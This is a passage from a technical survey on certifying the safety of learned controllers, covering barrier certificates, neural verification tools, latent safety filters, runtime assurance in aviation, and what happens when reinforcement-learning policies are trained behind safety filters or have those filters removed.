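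Even if a certificate covered every state, its guarantee would weaken quickly as the number of steps grew. With α₂ = 0.05, the lower bound on the probability of staying in S is 60 percent after ten steps and 1 percent after 90, or nine seconds at ten steps a second. For the bound to be 99 percent over an hour, α₂ would have to be 2.8·10⁻⁷. With α₁ still at 0.05, the formula then requires 2.7 billion transitions for a system with two state variables, which is more than eight years of data at ten transitions a second. Only δ does not accumulate with the steps, because it concerns a single data set, but it does accumulate over retraining, since each new policy needs a new sample.

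Wu and colleagues note that their theorems hold for any distribution of states, as long as the samples come from that distribution. A designer could therefore sample the states that the policy visits. α₁ would then limit the share of time spent in uncovered states, as long as the policy and its surroundings stay the same. The designer could also test whole runs, which is more direct. If 299 independent hours pass without a failure, the designer can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of hours under the same conditions are safe.

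*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) builds barrier certificates from a learned policy's trajectories. Its guarantees assume that trajectories sampled during training represent those in deployment, although the paper lists differences between training and deployment as one reason such guarantees can be loose. To reach rarely visited states, the method computes a stricter and a more permissive certificate and trains a generative model to produce states that only the permissive one accepts. Training then continues from those states. This bases the certificate on more varied trajectories, but the guarantee still assumes that they represent deployment.

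## Certificates that are themselves learned

Computing a barrier function on a grid quickly becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With about 100 points along each axis, storing one number per point for six state variables takes several terabytes, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six state variables. Each solution also covers only one arrangement of obstacles, so every new observation would require a new computation.

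A neural network can represent h without a grid. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained networks to approximate reachability values on problems with up to 80 state variables. But even a close approximation is not a certificate, because the proof of forward invariance needs a suitable action at every state of S.

### Training on sampled states

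Designers usually train h on a loss that adds up violations of the barrier conditions at sampled states. For a policy π, the loss is the sum of three averages:

- max{0, h(x) + ε} over sampled failure states,
- max{0, −h(x)} over sampled starting states,
- max{0, (1 − κ)·h(x) − h(f(x, π(x)))} over samples from the whole state space.

The first average pushes h below zero on the failure set, with a small ε > 0 to make the inequality strict. The second keeps the starting states inside S, and the last penalises violations of the one-step condition. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, used a continuous-time version to train a barrier function and a policy together. Their exact loss takes the worst violation over all states, so a value of zero proves h valid. Finding the worst state at every training step took too much computation, so they trained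 on samples and acknowledged that reaching zero on the sampled loss may not guarantee zero on the exact one. Their sampled formula also averages before it discards negative values, so a wide margin at some samples can cancel a violation at others.

A sampled loss is a soft constraint on the certificate, so h can be invalid even when the loss is low. Suppose a network replaces the car's stopping distance v²/10 with straight segments that match it at every whole number of m/s from 0 to 10. The network then errs on the side of caution, overestimating the stopping distance by at most 2.5 cm. With κ = 0.2 and distances up to 25 m, the one-step condition fails under full braking at only about 0.14 percent of the states in S, and the average shortfall over S is about a hundredth of a millimetre.

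Yet this h is invalid. At 10 m and 10 m/s its margin is zero. Full braking takes the car to 9.025 m and 9.5 m/s, but the segment requires 9.05 m at that speed, so the filter has no solution. The designer can repair the function by giving each segment the slope that v²/10 has at the segment's upper end. At 10 m/s, the car must then stay at least 11 m from the wall instead of 10 m.

Samples can prove the condition if they are dense enough. Let

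F(x) = h(f(x, π(x))) − (1 − κ)·h(x),

which is nonnegative wherever π meets the one-step condition. If F changes by at most L_F per unit of distance, then F ≥ L_F·r at a sample proves F ≥ 0 everywhere within distance r of it. But the samples must then cover the whole of S, so their number grows as fast as the grid that the network was supposed to replace.

### Bounds over small cells

Verification programs divide the state space into box-shaped cells and calculate a lower bound on F over each one. If no bound is negative, the condition holds everywhere. For example, F(x) = x − x² + 0.1 has a true minimum of 0.1 for x between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Since x may be as small as 0 and x² as large as 1, it gives a lower bound of −0.9, which is inconclusive. Repeatedly halving the inconclusive cells produces a proof with six cells. Linear bounds do better because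 they account for both terms containing the same x. On this range −x² is at least −x, so F is at least x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, and one cell is enough.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines linear bounds with repeated splitting. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how to give it the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as a single function. The verifier can process tens of thousands of cells at once on a graphics processor, and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Older approaches pass the inequality to logic solvers, integer programs or sum-of-squares programs. Li and colleagues note that these make little use of parallel hardware, and that integer and sum-of-squares programs work only for particular kinds of function, such as shallow piecewise-linear networks or polynomials.

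A proof that F ≥ 0 on S applies to one policy and one model of the dynamics. One policy is enough for a filter. If the action of a backup policy π satisfies the condition at every state of S, then a suitable action exists at each of those states, and the filter can use h to protect any other policy. Most methods for verifying neural barrier functions assume full knowledge of the system, according to the literature review in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026).

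The bounds can also replace the samples during training. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) penalises the worst value that the bounds allow on the failure set, on the starting set and along the boundary h = 0. A loss of zero then proves that the certificate is valid. In continuous time, the condition on the rate of change has to hold only at the boundary, but the boundary moves whenever training changes the network. The program therefore recomputes an enclosure of the boundary in each round by splitting the state space and discarding regions where h cannot be zero. The dynamics contain no free action, so the result certifies a controller already in place and does not provide a filter for other controllers.

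### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed set of active neurons, h is a linear function plus a constant, so a verifier can examine h piece by piece without approximating it. A network with n neurons can have as many as 2ⁿ pieces, as *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out. For 64 neurons that limit is about 1.8·10¹⁹, although most combinations of active neurons never occur.

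*SEEV* (2024) describes an algorithm that enumerates the combinations. The algorithm checks that the protected set contains no failure states and that the barrier condition holds on each piece. It checks the hinges, where pieces meet, separately because h has no single gradient there. If a check fails, it returns a counterexample for further training.

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, uses an integer variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off, and a solver searches for a system state that violates the conditions. The solver can rule out many on-off combinations at once, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. The dynamics must also be piecewise linear, so designers often replace them with another ReLU network.

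### Counterexamples and retraining

Because an exact check is slow, training programs usually look for violations with faster methods first. A common method starts from a state and follows the gradient toward larger violations. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that such a search explores only a small neighbourhood. It may find no violations even though some remain elsewhere, and the exact check then runs too early.

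Their method looks for whole regions of violations:

1. It samples states, labels each one according to whether it violates a condition, and trains a collection of decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the state space into boxes.
2. It draws new states from the boxes that the trees classify as violating, tests each state exactly, and retrains h on the real violations.
3. When it has found no new violations for a set number of rounds, it runs a MILP. The solver proves the conditions, returns a counterexample for more training, or reaches no conclusion.

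The MILP has to prove two statements: that every state with h ≥ 0 is permitted, and that the backup policy keeps the next state in the same set. This is the one-step condition with κ = 1. The backup policy is a fixed linear controller with limits on its output, and h is a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. Clement and colleagues compared the method with gradient search, giving each run at most 150 minutes:

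| System and number of state variables | Share certified, gradient search | Share certified, regions | Time, gradient search | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle, 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model racing car, 4 | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Cart-pole, 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm, 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

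The shares are averages over three random initialisations, and the times for gradient search varied widely across the three. The method helped least on the cart-pole, where boxes fit the curved failure boundary poorly. On the robot arm, drawing states uniformly instead of from the boxes produced no certificate within 5,000 training rounds, while the region method produced one in about 2,100.

A share of 100 percent would mean that the certificate covers every state from which the backup policy avoids a violation for 100 steps. A better backup policy could protect states outside this set, so these figures do not measure how much of the viability kernel the certificate covers.

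The resulting filter passes an action if the known dynamics predict a next state in S, and otherwise applies the backup policy. Clement and colleagues prove that the system then stays in S forever, whatever policy the filter protects. The proof assumes that the ReLU network modeling the dynamics under the backup policy is exact on all of S. They suggest accounting for the network's error with an additional margin during verification, like the buffers for model error described earlier.

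They also tested the filter on a model racing car. In five simulated runs with randomly placed obstacles, the car collided every time without the filter and never with it. The backup policy on its own collided in four of five runs, so at least one premise of the proof did not hold. For example, the verified model keeps the free space on either side of the car constant, but obstacles change it. The filter also braked whenever the predicted state lay outside S, and the certificate does not cover that response. The safe runs, including one on a real track with six obstacles, are therefore experimental evidence rather than consequences of the theorem.

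### Hard-constrained training for random systems

For systems with random disturbances, a certificate can bound the probability of failure. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) look for a function W that is nonnegative everywhere, at most 1 at every starting state and at least 20 at every failure state. Its expected value must also fall continuously until the system reaches a goal. By the same reasoning as Ville's inequality, the system then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of failing before reaching the goal.

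Their loss is the sum, over all cells, of the largest violation that the bounds allow. When it reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the probability of success is at least 95 percent. Conversely, if a network satisfies the conditions strictly, the loss tends to zero as the cells shrink. The program therefore splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbours that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

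The number of cells still grows quickly. Kong and colleagues measured this on geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose noise grows with the state, and also tried a second method based on a million samples:

| State variables | Cells | Time for a full proof | Time with a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 min | 93 s |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 min | 31 s |
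| 5 | 342,208 | 32 h | 31 s |
| 10 | – | not attempted | 94 s |

An earlier method, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards, ran out of memory at three variables but was faster on a two-variable pendulum, taking 129 seconds against 423.

The sampling method uses a linear program to adjust only the last layer of a trained network. Kong and colleagues guarantee, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the conditions hold except in a region of at most about 0.013 percent of the volume. As with the certificates of Wu and colleagues, a policy might steer the system into that region, and the bound on the failure probability follows only if the conditions hold there too. The experiment also gives evidence against relying on ordinary training, because in every case the trained network violated a condition at one or more samples before the linear program adjusted its last layer.

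The cell method can train the controller together with its certificate, so it needs no separate backup policy. Kong and colleagues did this for four systems with two or three state variables. Training took about 23 hours for a model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft that had to change from near-hover to forward flight. In all four cases, the proof covers the given random model and the trained controller, but only until the system first reaches its goal.

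### Invariant polytopes with 56 state variables

Covering a set with cells becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, but a box in n dimensions has only 2n faces. In continuous time, a box is forward invariant if the motion never points outward on any face. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, compute one bound on the motion for each face, so the proof only requires checking the signs of these bounds.

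Plain boxes do not suit machines with inertia. If position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1, a machine at position 1 with velocity 1 leaves the box whatever force it applies. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore allow polytopes, which also limit combinations of variables. For example, if the force is u = −2·p − 3·v for position p and velocity v, the box becomes an invariant polytope once p + v is also limited to between −1 and 1. Where p = 1, v is at most 0, so the position does not increase. Where v = 1, p is between −1 and 0, so the acceleration is at most −1. Where p + v = 1, the sum falls at a rate of 2. By symmetry, the state cannot leave through the opposite faces either.

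The method treats each such limit as an additional coordinate, so the polytope becomes a box in a larger space. Training adds a penalty for every bound with the wrong sign. This penalty is soft, but the program checks all the signs after each training step and stops only when they are correct. The resulting guarantee is hard and applies to the trained controller itself, under every disturbance within known limits.

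The largest example is a row of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, in which disturbances change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10 percent. The calculation uses 84 coordinates, or 168 faces. Preparation took 478 seconds and training took 1,040 seconds, compared with 7 seconds of training for four vehicles. The problem is somewhat easier than its size suggests, because it consists of 28 copies of a two-variable vehicle that share one network. The loss contained no task reward, so the experiment does not show how much such a guarantee would reduce performance.

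Using one bound for a whole face can be very conservative. On a Segway model with three state variables and 2 percent uncertainty in each parameter, Harapanahalli and Coogan certified a set with only about a hundredth of the volume of the one found by an earlier method, which samples the set's boundary. Their method needed 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for the earlier one. They suspect their set is smaller because the designer fixes the polytope's shape before training, while the earlier method adapts it.

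In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) avoid certifying a large learned set by simulating a learned backup policy forward until the system enters a small certified set. They do this for systems with up to 10 state variables.

### Value functions learned from recorded data

All these proofs need a model of the dynamics. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a barrier function from recorded states and actions, using the recursion for reachability values given earlier. Its filter still needs the dynamics at run time to calculate how an action changes the margin. The paper proves one-step forward invariance for an ideal case without learning errors, so the theorem does not certify the trained network.

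The recursion also has useless solutions, since any constant below the smallest value of l satisfies it. Tayal and colleagues therefore use a discounted version, which has a single solution and is common in learned reachability:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{l(x), max V(next state)}.

For γ below 1, this value is too optimistic because it gives weight to the distance the car has left before it crashes. For the car at 10 m/s with l = d, the discounted value should be positive only from 10 m outwards, but it is positive from 9.3 m at γ = 0.99, from 7.1 m at γ = 0.95 and from 5.2 m at γ = 0.9. Even a perfectly trained network would classify some states as safe when a crash is unavoidable. The error disappears as γ approaches 1. A designer can also compensate for it by subtracting a buffer from V, but has to know how large the buffer should be.

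### Certificates from camera images

Some failures can't be written as a formula. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets should not spill them, but its joint angles don't determine whether it has. Latent safety filters use a world model that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels replaces l. Reinforcement learning then approximates the reachability value in the latent space.

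Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that value functions trained this way are unsuitable for smooth barrier filtering. A classifier's output is close to one constant on safe states and another on failed ones. The value is the worst output along the future trajectory, so it jumps in the same way. Suppose a perfect classifier gives the car +1 in front of the wall and −1 behind it. Without discounting, V is then +1 throughout the viability kernel and −1 outside it. Every action that keeps the car in the kernel keeps V at +1, so the one-step condition is the same for every κ. When the car is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the filter lets it coast, then requires full braking a metre later. A distance-based margin with κ = 0.2 would already require braking at 4 m/s² at 11 m.

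Nakamura and colleagues also prove that V changes with the state at most max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γ·L_f)} times as fast as l, where L_f limits how much one step can enlarge the difference between two states. They conclude that smooth value functions require smooth margins, but the theorem is an upper bound, so it shows only that a smooth l is sufficient. The theorem also requires γ·L_f < 1. For the car, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, L_f is about 1.05, so γ must be below about 0.95. With γ that low, the discounted value is noticeably too optimistic.

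The training data are also a problem, because reinforcement learning estimates values mostly for the actions of the safety policy it is training, while a barrier filter has to evaluate the actions of the task policy. A safety policy may never grasp the bag, so the network learns little about which ways of grasping it are dangerous.

Nakamura and colleagues address the first problem with a penalty on the slope of the classifier's output between safe and failed examples, which needs no additional labels. For the second, they take half of the training trajectories from a task policy. They tested the result on a robot arm that lifted the bag under a policy trained from both safe and unsafe demonstrations, with 60 trials for each filter:

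| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill in these trials, so the benefit is in task performance. In another test, a barrier filter trained without the task policy's trajectories allowed spills in 20 percent of trials.

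In a simulation with a steered car, the smooth classifier reduced the filter's average correction by 45 percent compared with switching, and the ordinary classifier reduced it by 13 percent. But the two reductions were measured against different baselines, and the corrections of the two barrier filters averaged 1.1 and 1.3, with standard deviations of about 1.

Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot give formal guarantees because their representation, dynamics and values are learned. The verification methods above would not easily supply such guarantees, because the latent spaces have at least 512 dimensions and halving each axis once would produce at least 2⁵¹² cells.

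Even a complete proof in the latent space would not show that the failure label is correct. A verifier has to check h against a definition of failure, and the only one available here is the classifier, so the verifier could prove only that the latent state never enters the region the classifier labels as failed. If the classifier labels some images of spilled sweets as safe, S contains real failures, and forward invariance may keep the robot among them. The same happens if the sweets fall where no camera sees them, or if the world model compresses a spilled and an unspilled bag into the same latent state. In the car simulation, where the true failures are known, the smooth classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.991 out of 1. This score measures errors on a sample of images and does not bound the errors on images that a new policy will produce.

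## Whether the guarantee belongs to the policy or to the filter

A safety filter protects a machine whatever its policy proposes, so the proof of forward invariance doesn't show whether the policy would be safe without the filter. This matters when engineers want to switch the filter off, for example because it needs too much computation or the machine's sensors are too noisy for it. Designers can keep the filter on permanently, use it only during training, or restrict the policy to safe actions.

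### Training and running behind the same filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, study a policy that learns behind a filter and later runs behind the same one. They call an action safe if every next state it can lead to, whatever the disturbance, lies in the viability kernel. A *perfect* filter φ has two properties at every state x of the kernel:

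1. For every proposal u, the executed action φ(x, u) is safe.
2. If u is already safe, then φ(x, u) = u.

The learner treats the filter as part of its environment. It proposes u, but the reward and the next state are those of φ(x, u). The theorem has three parts:

- The system never leaves the kernel during training, whichever learning algorithm the designer uses.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement learning problems also converges behind the filter.
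- If a policy's return behind the filter is within ε of the highest possible, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The first part is the induction from the one-step condition. The second holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary problem, with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. For the third, let V*(x) be the best return that a safe policy can achieve from state x. It satisfies

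V*(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + γ·E[V*(next state)] }.

With the filter in place, the maximum is over all proposals u in U, with the executed action φ(x, u) in place of u. As u ranges over U, φ(x, u) takes exactly the safe values, so this maximum equals the one over safe actions. The equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal too.

Learning errors therefore cost reward but not safety. With a crash penalty, by contrast, a policy can be almost optimal and still crash.

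The theorem assumes that:

- the kernel is closed and not empty, and every training episode starts in it;
- the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists and stays the same throughout.

There are also technical conditions on measurability. Convergence further requires that the algorithm's own conditions, such as trying the relevant actions often enough, hold with the filter in place. Assuming a nonempty kernel excludes some common models. For example, if every state variable has Gaussian noise, no state belongs to the kernel.

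A perfect filter also requires the exact kernel, which designers rarely have. The same proof works for a smaller controlled invariant set S, provided that the filter allows every action that keeps the system in S. The policy and filter together then achieve the best return among policies that stay in S. So if the policy is trained with the filter in place, the filter lowers the best achievable return only by forbidding actions that would have been safe.

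### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. In the Goal task, a small car drives to a fixed point in a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along the edge of a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. The car receives 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for computing the kernel on a grid. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a safety value function, and built two filters from them:

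- The value filter passes a proposed action if the learned value function classifies it as safe.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It passes the action if the simulated car safely comes almost to a stop.

Training used five random seeds per method. The rollout filter allowed no violations during training in either task. The value filter allowed some, because the learned value function has errors. Both methods without a filter had more. Constrained Policy Optimization, which keeps the expected cost within a budget, had the most in the Goal task. Plain soft actor-critic, for which a violation simply ended the episode, had the most in the Circle task.

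The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the others. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the rest. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter concentrated the training data on productive driving, because without it, fast driving near the walls leads to many crashes.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. Training the fallback policy had already taken 2 million simulated steps, whereas Oh and colleagues compared the methods at 100,000 and 150,000 steps. Constrained Policy Optimization also used smaller neural networks than the other methods, which may have lowered its reward. On a real car, the model errors discussed earlier would affect the rollouts.

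The theorem requires the same filter in training and in operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots for a competitive game, describes using the same filter as critical to its method. The policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections by the filter. A different valid filter would still keep the robot safe, but those tactics might no longer work well.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

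Aircraft already use the permanent arrangement under the name *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident over Arizona in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected an imminent crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

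The Air Force had installed the system on these jets less than two years earlier. It monitors a human pilot, but the same principle applies to a neural network because the protection does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers can therefore verify the assurance system once and keep the result when they change the primary controller. This is attractive in commercial aviation, where the most serious failures must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate that testing alone could hardly demonstrate for a learned policy.

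Hobbs and colleagues point out that forward invariance is a property of the closed loop, meaning the machine together with everything that controls it. They add that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system's safety, but that some confidence in the primary controller is still needed. If one of the filter's assumptions fails, for instance because the model is wrong, a careful policy may still avoid an accident that a reckless one would cause.

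### Why unsafe proposals survive training

The theorem of Oh and colleagues allows the policy to propose unsafe actions. Suppose the car driving at the wall earns a reward equal to the distance it covers in each step, and its filter applies the action nearest to the proposed one that keeps the car in the kernel. One optimal policy always proposes +3 m/s², the highest acceleration. The filter turns each proposal into the highest safe acceleration, and no other safe way of driving gets the car further at any moment. The car approaches fast, brakes at the last possible moment and stops at the wall. Without the filter, the same policy starting 12 m away at 10 m/s hits the wall at 13.1 m/s.

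Training does not discourage unsafe proposals, because the filter overrides them before they take effect. When the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the filter applies full braking whatever the policy proposes. Proposing to brake and proposing to accelerate then lead to the same reward and next state, so training does not favor either.

How the algorithm stores its experience can reinforce the problem. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), algorithms that learn only from their current policy's choices must record the proposed action, not the corrected one. If the policy proposes to accelerate and the filter brakes instead, the algorithm then credits the good result to accelerating. Algorithms that can also learn from other controllers' actions may record the corrected action instead, as if an expert had chosen it.

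The designer can break the tie between policies that propose safe actions and policies that rely on the filter by subtracting a small penalty c > 0 from the reward whenever the filter changes the proposed action. A policy that proposes the best safe actions itself never incurs this penalty and still achieves the best safe return. Any policy that needs corrections achieves at most that return minus the penalties, so it is no longer optimal. Any positive c works because the filter already prevents policies from gaining reward through unsafe actions. The crash penalty in the safe value function theorem, by contrast, has to exceed a threshold. The argument covers only optimal policies, and a trained network may still propose unsafe actions in some states.

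### Removing the filter after training

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, tested what happens when the filter is removed. A simulated robot had to steer to a goal in a small arena with one obstacle. Hitting the obstacle reduced the reward but did not end the episode. They trained policies behind a barrier filter, using ten random seeds. The robot learned to reach its goal with the filter on, but drove through the obstacle when the filter was turned off. A real four-wheeled robot with one of these policies did the same. The learned value function was high inside the obstacle, which the filter had kept the robot from entering.

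Guerrier and colleagues then phased the filter out during training. Near the obstacle, the robot took a weighted average of the filter's action and the policy's, and the filter's weight fell gradually to zero over 5 million steps. The robot first learned to reach the goal and then to go around the obstacle without help. If it entered the collision zone, it often drove out again. This training gives up the filter's protection because the robot learns about collisions by having them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a machine that a collision would destroy.

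Yang, Werner and colleagues propose to keep the full filter during training and to charge the policy for needing it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, subtract one penalty when the proposed action violates the barrier condition and another that grows with the size of the filter's correction. They claim that the policy absorbs the safety constraint in this way and no longer needs a filter when it runs. They tested the claim on a simulated robot that drives to a goal among randomly placed obstacles, using more than 1,000 test environments:

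| Method of training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalties | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalties only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without a filter, the policy trained with a filter but no penalties did worse than the policy trained without a filter. Adding penalties prevented most of this loss, but switching off the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. Without a filter at run time, training with penalties alone gave almost the same result as training with both penalties and a filter, and the difference could be due to chance. When random disturbances affected the robot's motion, training with both did better, with a success rate of 91.7 percent against 87.6 percent.

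Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. It avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its speed command would have led to a collision. It also climbed steps 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. These demonstrations show that the training transfers to a complicated machine, but they don't measure how often the robot would fail.

The paper's theorem does not support removing the filter either. For a controller that satisfies the continuous-time barrier condition in every state, it bounds how far the margin can fall when the controller runs in discrete steps. The bound has the same form as the earlier one for model errors. During training, the policy and filter together satisfy the condition. After training, the policy runs alone, so the theorem applies only if someone proves that the policy satisfies the condition by itself.

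### Kim's crowd study

A simulation by Kim gives a less favourable picture of barrier penalties. A robot with commanded speed had to cross a crowd of moving obstacles. Kim trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an additional barrier penalty modelled on CBF-RL, then ran both with and without a barrier filter. With 20 obstacles and 500 episodes for each combination, the collision rates were:

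| Policy | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| Barrier penalty in the reward | 15.6% | 9.8% |

The filter reduced collisions by far more than chance would explain, but the effect of the penalty is less certain. If the policies were equally safe, a difference as large as that between 19.4 and 15.6 percent would still arise about one time in nine with 500 independent episodes per combination. With the filter on, the difference between the policies is even smaller. Kim calls the policy with the penalty "safety-informed" because the penalty influences training but does not prevent the policy from choosing any action.

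The filter did not prevent all collisions because its premises did not hold. For a robot whose speed is commanded directly, stopping is always safe among fixed obstacles, but a person can walk into a stopped robot. If the robot's top speed is 1 m/s and a person approaches it at 1.5 m/s, the gap closes at 0.5 m/s even when the robot retreats at full speed, so a barrier function based on distance is not valid. Kim notes that a guarantee among moving obstacles requires a limit on their speed and enough control authority to respond.

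Kim's explanations for the remaining collisions include conflicting constraints, numerical tolerances, and the 0.1-second control step, during which a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 15 cm. The collisions do not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which assumes a perfect filter.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Kim's policy was trained with the penalty but no filter, so its results are weak evidence about the full CBF-RL method. Yang and colleagues' navigation test used stationary obstacles, which made the task easier. It shows that a policy can learn to do most of what a filter does under the conditions it was trained in. In Kim's study, many collisions remained despite the penalty, and even an imperfect filter prevented some of them. Neither study establishes forward invariance for a policy without a filter.

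The results also depend on the details of training. When Guerrier and colleagues used only a penalty for deviating from the filter's actions, their robot learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle, but Yang and colleagues' penalty-only policy succeeded in more than nine tests out of ten. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents in various configurations and tested each with and without runtime assurance. They concluded that agents trained with runtime assurance always risk becoming dependent on it. When they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning, they found comparisons that favoured the new methods, for example by giving them easier starting positions. After they corrected for this, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared.

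### Policies that can choose only safe actions

A designer can also make unsafe proposals impossible. Let ū(x) be the highest acceleration that keeps the car in its kernel. The network outputs a number s between 0 and 1, and the controller applies the acceleration

u = −5 + s·(ū(x) + 5).

When the car is 11 m from the wall at 10 m/s, ū is 0, so s = 1 means coasting and s = 0.5 means braking at 2.5 m/s². At 10 m, every s means full braking. Every network is safe in this arrangement, including an untrained one. Tabas and Zhang's power grid controller used the same principle. But the controller must compute ū(x) from the model, the certificate and the measured state at every step. The guarantee therefore depends on the same assumptions as a filter's, and it no longer holds if somebody runs the network without this calculation.

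*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) instead puts the guarantee into the network's weights. The method places a buffer region next to the failure set and forces the policy to be *affine* there, meaning each output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. An affine function on a region with flat sides takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region.

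Suppose a policy sets the speed of a robot that must not move past 1 m, with a buffer from 0.6 to 1 m. If the policy's speed is zero or negative at both ends of the buffer, it is zero or negative everywhere in between, so the robot cannot drive across. With steps of 0.1 s and a top speed of 3 m/s, the robot moves at most 0.3 m per step, so it cannot jump over the 0.4 m buffer.

The method needs a bound on how nonlinear the dynamics are in the buffer, but not a formula for them. Suppose the rate at which the state approaches the limit differs from an affine function by at most ε. If this rate is no higher than −2ε at every corner, it cannot be positive anywhere in the buffer, because the rate elsewhere can exceed the highest corner value by at most 2ε. Bouvier and colleagues estimate the nonlinearity numerically, so the proof is only as reliable as that estimate. The number of corners also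 grows quickly with dimension, since a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ.

The guarantee begins only when training has produced a policy that passes the check, so the robot can still fail during training. The original method also requires deterministic dynamics, a single affine limit and a relative degree of 1, so it covers a robot whose speed is commanded directly but not the car. *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extends the method to systems with inertia by using the affine region to slow the machine before it reaches the limit. The paper demonstrates this on a pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

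### Switching among controllers with a shared certificate

Another way to make every policy safe is to let the network choose from a list of controllers that engineers have certified in advance. Controlled invariance requires only one safe action in each state, but here every available choice must be safe. The policy can then be random, badly trained or still learning without endangering the machine.

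Certifying each controller separately does not guarantee that a policy switching between them is safe. Suppose the state is a pair (a, b). Controller 1 replaces a with 2b and sets b to zero. Controller 2 replaces b with 2a and sets a to zero. Either controller alone brings the state to zero within two steps. But if a policy alternates between them, starting with Controller 1 at (0, 1), the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling in size at every step.

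In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) gave each controller of a simulated quadcopter its own certificate, so their theorem did not rule out this problem. Their experiment still illustrates that safety can be separate from performance. In 40 flights with each policy, neither the trained policy nor one that chose controllers at random broke a limit. The random policy earned less reward and switched controllers an average of 987 times per ten-second flight, compared with 27 for the trained policy.

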